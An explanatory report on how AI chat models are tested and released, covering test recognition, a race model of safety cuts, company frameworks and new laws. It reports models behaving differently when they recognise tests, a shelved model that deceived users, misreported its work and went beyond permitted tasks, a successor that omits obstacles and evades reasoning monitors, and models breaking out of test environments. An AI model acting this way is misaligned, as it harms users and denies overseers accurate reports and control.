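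Recognising tests can greatly improve a model's score. In a hypothetical example, a model flatters users in 5 per cent of ordinary conversations, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and never flatters anyone in those. It will flatter in only 1 per cent of all tests (20 per cent of 5 per cent). A company might release it expecting a fifth of the failures that users will see. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise, but no closer to the true rate of 5 per cent.

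Persona tests may be especially easy for models to recognise, because a simulated user who moves from loneliness to divine revelation in six messages does not write much like a real person who has been awake all night. Replays have the advantage that the conversations really happened, which OpenAI gives as one of its reasons for using them. But preparing real conversations for a test can also introduce clues. To protect their participants, Moore and colleagues replaced names with invented full names, some with professional titles. They warn that these could look out of place in a casual chat and allow the model to recognise the test.

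## Competition, company rules and law: what can stop a release

A test protects users only if a bad result can delay or stop a release. In several of the cases so far, the people deciding on a launch were thinking about a competitor. Google sped up its reviews after ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI reportedly timed GPT-4o's launch to come before a Google event. A mathematical model from 2013 helps explain how competition can lead developers to take fewer precautions than they otherwise would.

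### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

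A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The expected cost is therefore ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

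*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

When there are more rivals, each team chooses a lower level of safety, because it is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the team whose missing precautions matter, while the gain from skipping precautions stays the same. The table shows the results for μ = 1.

| Teams | Safety chosen, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster | Safety chosen, *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster |
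|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.67 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.40 | 60% |

Extra rivals can make the race less dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team seldom wins against many others. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give a 3.0 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

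If everyone's capability is public, a leader that is ahead by Δ can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, before the runner-up has a reason to overtake it by taking more risk. At full enmity (*e* = 1), this limit equals the lead, so cutting the lead from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the limit from 0.8 to 0.3.

Several of these assumptions fit chat products badly. No single release ends the competition, since companies release new versions every few months and several of them share the market. Google launched Bard after ChatGPT and Bing and still had a chance to attract users, so a company that delays loses some customers but not the whole market. This should make companies more careful than the teams in the model. On the other hand, a disaster in the model is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, but when a chatbot encourages someone to give up his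 medication, he and his family bear most of the harm. A company with few users can also hurt the ones it has, whereas in the model only the winner's precautions matter.

The model also treats safety only as something that slows a team down. That describes the hurried week of tests before GPT-4o's launch, but not HH, the flattering update of April 2025. HH won its A/B test partly because users liked the flattery, so OpenAI would have been tempted to release it even without a rival. Bing's threats to customers, by contrast, were bad for business, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to prevent them. Each team in the model also knows exactly how much risk it is taking, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and could not have known its risk.

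Armstrong and colleagues also describe a ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others. This part of their work applies better to chat products. Weeks after ChatGPT appeared, for example, Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. OpenAI and Anthropic have since allowed for competitors' behaviour in their written safety rules.

### OpenAI's framework and its clause on rivals

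OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles its models' most dangerous capabilities. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

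A risk qualifies for the list only if it is plausible, measurable, new and severe, where "severe" means the kind of catastrophe that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for in 2024. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. HH's flattery was a plausible danger that OpenAI could have measured, but such a failure harms people one at a time, often over weeks, and the company can withdraw the model.

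OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it judged that the risks did not fit these criteria. It said it would instead rely on measures including a ban on using its products for political manipulation, investigations of misuse, and research into how its models affect users emotionally. Recent models had reached only "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so the change did not release any model known to be blocked, but it removed the only category under which a very manipulative model might have failed.

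In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was not convinced by OpenAI's argument. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused the company. He is right, because a company can support laws on labelling AI content and also measure how easily its model persuades people.

The framework applies to a new or updated product only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards do not cover. OpenAI cited this rule when reporters asked why it had released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. SplxAI, which sells red-teaming and so had a commercial interest in finding faults, then ran more than 1,000 simulated tests and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow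 misuse. Like the trigger for the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, the rule would not cover a change that affected only a model's personality.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. The change may apply only to that area of capability. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. In its shorter public summary, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune reported that this line drew criticism.

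The conditions are stricter than that line suggests, but they still let OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. Suppose safety could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90. If a rival released a comparable model at 50, OpenAI could drop to 51, and if the rival then fell to 30, OpenAI could drop to 31. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as the rival gets worse, because a second source of dangerous help adds less danger once anyone can get that help elsewhere. The clause covers only the three listed areas. It doesn't affect an assistant's manner towards its users, because the framework sets no requirements for that.

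In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Its November releases still used the same three areas and two levels.

### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic made a firmer promise to temporarily stop training more powerful models if a model's dangerous capabilities exceeded the company's ability to make it safe, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes that commitment. Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the policy has centred on a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with provision for outside review. It also has an appendix on competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead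 over a competitor.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's main reason as a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all leading developers do, so if Anthropic paused alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The race model supports this argument only in part. In the model, a developer with a large lead can be more careful. But in the simplest version, the race also becomes safer when a team drops out, because the others have one fewer rival. With full enmity, going from three teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 50 per cent. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on the remaining developers being less careful than Anthropic, which the model does not assume. That may be true, but every developer can believe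 the same about its rivals.

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also postponed training its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

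The pause shows that a company can hold back a model without a written duty to do so, even under strong competition. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, which a promise would make harder. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic delayed general release because it first wanted better systems for detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

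### Whether a persona failure can block a launch

Neither company's framework makes a persona failure grounds for blocking a launch. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, but the addition covered models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a severe scale. An assistant that tells one lonely man that his family is against him would not reach that threshold.

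The nearest thing to such a rule is OpenAI's promise, after it withdrew HH, to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI made that promise in a post-mortem, not in the framework, and has not published a pass mark for it. OpenAI now runs more relevant tests. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, has sections on mental health conversations with simulated users and on deceiving users about work. But a company can still release a model after publishing a poor score. OpenAI did this in July with a voice model that had scored lower than its predecessor on emotional reliance.

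OpenAI's Model Spec covers persona. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, including honesty, care and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. The Spec is therefore a goal for training, since requiring strict compliance before release would have kept those models off the market.

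### Two warnings in 2026

OpenAI responded very differently to two internal warnings in 2026. In the first, two employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times article carried by DT Next. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, and several other developers disclosed similar incidents.

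The Times saw the messages, so the account does not depend only on the employees' memories. But the employees were unnamed, the full exchange is not public, and the Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. In the remarks the Times published, he did not deny the executives' reply. If the account is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence that a release date limited safety work, though that work concerned security, not how the assistant treated users.

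The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

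In a hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder of invoices. It also deletes some old contracts but reports only the tidying, so the user does not know the contracts are gone. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off with the new model, which was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. An assistant that persists is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

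OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite competition from Anthropic, which launched a new model on the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*).

OpenAI has not explained why it acted on one warning and not the other, but the two cases differed in several ways. The two employees who complained about monitoring had no bad score to show, because the company was not measuring the problem they raised. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in existing tests. The head of safety systems defended the decision on Astra in public, whereas the two employees had to persuade executives by email.

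The timing probably mattered more. By late September OpenAI was under investigation and had paused training of its most capable models, and its chief executive had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Another release that misbehaved would have been much more embarrassing then than in the spring. Holding back the model may also have done OpenAI little commercial harm, because it had started releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a new flagship to sell. Without access to the internal discussions, it is impossible to say whether the same test results would have stopped a launch in the spring.

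OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a stricter process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended.

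The new model still had some of the problems that had counted against GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to "omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. Its companion model, Sol, had the same fault. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI said it was investigating the cause.

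OpenAI had criticised two things in GPT-6.1 Astra, one of which was how it reported its work to the user. GPT-6.2 was worse in this respect than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. It may still have been far better than GPT-6.1, which the published comparison does not cover. OpenAI released GPT-6.2, so a decline on one such test is not enough to block a launch. OpenAI has not published how large a decline would be enough.

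The alignment scores also became harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors a model's written reasoning. It may therefore behave worse than GPT-6 Astra even where their scores are similar.

### What the law requires

Four official measures deal more directly with manipulation, sycophancy or emotional dependence. They differ greatly in how much they can do before a product is released.

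| Measure | Testing before release | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter, December 2025 | Requested | Outside auditors, if the company admits them | None for refusing, but states can sue under existing laws |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Not required | A state office receives annual reports from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
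| China's interim measures, in force since July 2026 | A safety assessment, in the December 2025 draft | Provincial internet regulators, in the draft | Warnings, orders to correct faults and suspension, in the draft |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Required of companies that sign, for the risks it lists | Outside evaluators in many cases, and the EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

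Dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Their letter comes closest to describing the failures in the cases above. They asked the companies to test for these outputs before offering a model to the public. They also asked that independent auditors examine models before release and be free to publish their findings without the company's permission. Such an auditor might have found HH's flattery and made it public before April 2025.

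But a letter cannot force a company to do any of this. The attorneys general can sue a company under consumer protection laws if it misleads people about its product's safety, as eight of them did with OpenAI in October 2026. Such a lawsuit usually comes after people have been hurt, but it can still change later releases if the company expects to have to explain to a judge why it ignored a warning.

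In a lawsuit, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary order that would prevent OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable. If granted, the order would require someone outside the company to approve a launch, which neither OpenAI's framework nor its old safety board with Microsoft provided for.

California's SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots that only do things like customer service. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. The operator must also tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours,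 it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break.

The rule about suicide can keep a product off the market only if the company lacks the required procedure. The law sets no minimum score for that procedure, so a company could claim to comply by pointing to crisis-line referrals like those Google says Gemini gave Jonathan Gavalas. The minimum damages are also small for a large company. Ten thousand successful claims at $1,000 each would cost $10 million, and each user would first have to show an injury.

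Help Net Security notes that most rules of this kind rely on telling people they are talking to a machine, and that some users still perceive a chatbot as human after being told. A notice might have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, but it would do less for a man who knows that ChatGPT is software and believes it has revealed a secret to him.

China's measures on human-like services regulate the user's relationship with the service more directly. According to Help Net Security, they set emotional boundaries and call on providers to prevent overdependence and the replacement of social contact. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft would have required a safety assessment of a human-like service at launch and again when it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The final text may differ on these points. The South China Morning Post reported in July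 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the rules approached. Companies were withdrawing features before any regulator had punished them, although some of those features may have been harmless.

The European code has the largest penalties and the clearest duty to test in advance. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks before release, including harmful manipulation, and to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, and can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

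OpenAI's response shows that this may mean little for an assistant's persona. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under the framework, the company estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, but not yet from manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", has set no risk levels for it, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

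That argument is reasonable for the dangers OpenAI emphasises, such as election interference. A model writes much the same political advertisement for an honest campaign as for a fake one, so the company may have to monitor who is using it and for what. The argument is much weaker for an assistant that manipulates its own user, because simulated users and replays of real conversations can reveal that before release, and OpenAI already uses both. If the AI Office accepts OpenAI's approach, a company could comply with the code without scoring any model on a manipulation test that it might fail.

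Definitions of severe harm leave a similar gap. OpenAI's document covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a faulty update led an assistant to encourage 60 people, in separate conversations, to harm themselves, it would be hard to call this a single incident.

Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block releases. Mathur reports that it would require independent testing and give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies would also have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security before training it or using it internally. Evaluators with that access could have read the Slack channel where OpenAI's staff discussed HH's sycophancy, but regulators could have blocked the update only if the law counted flattery as an unacceptable risk.
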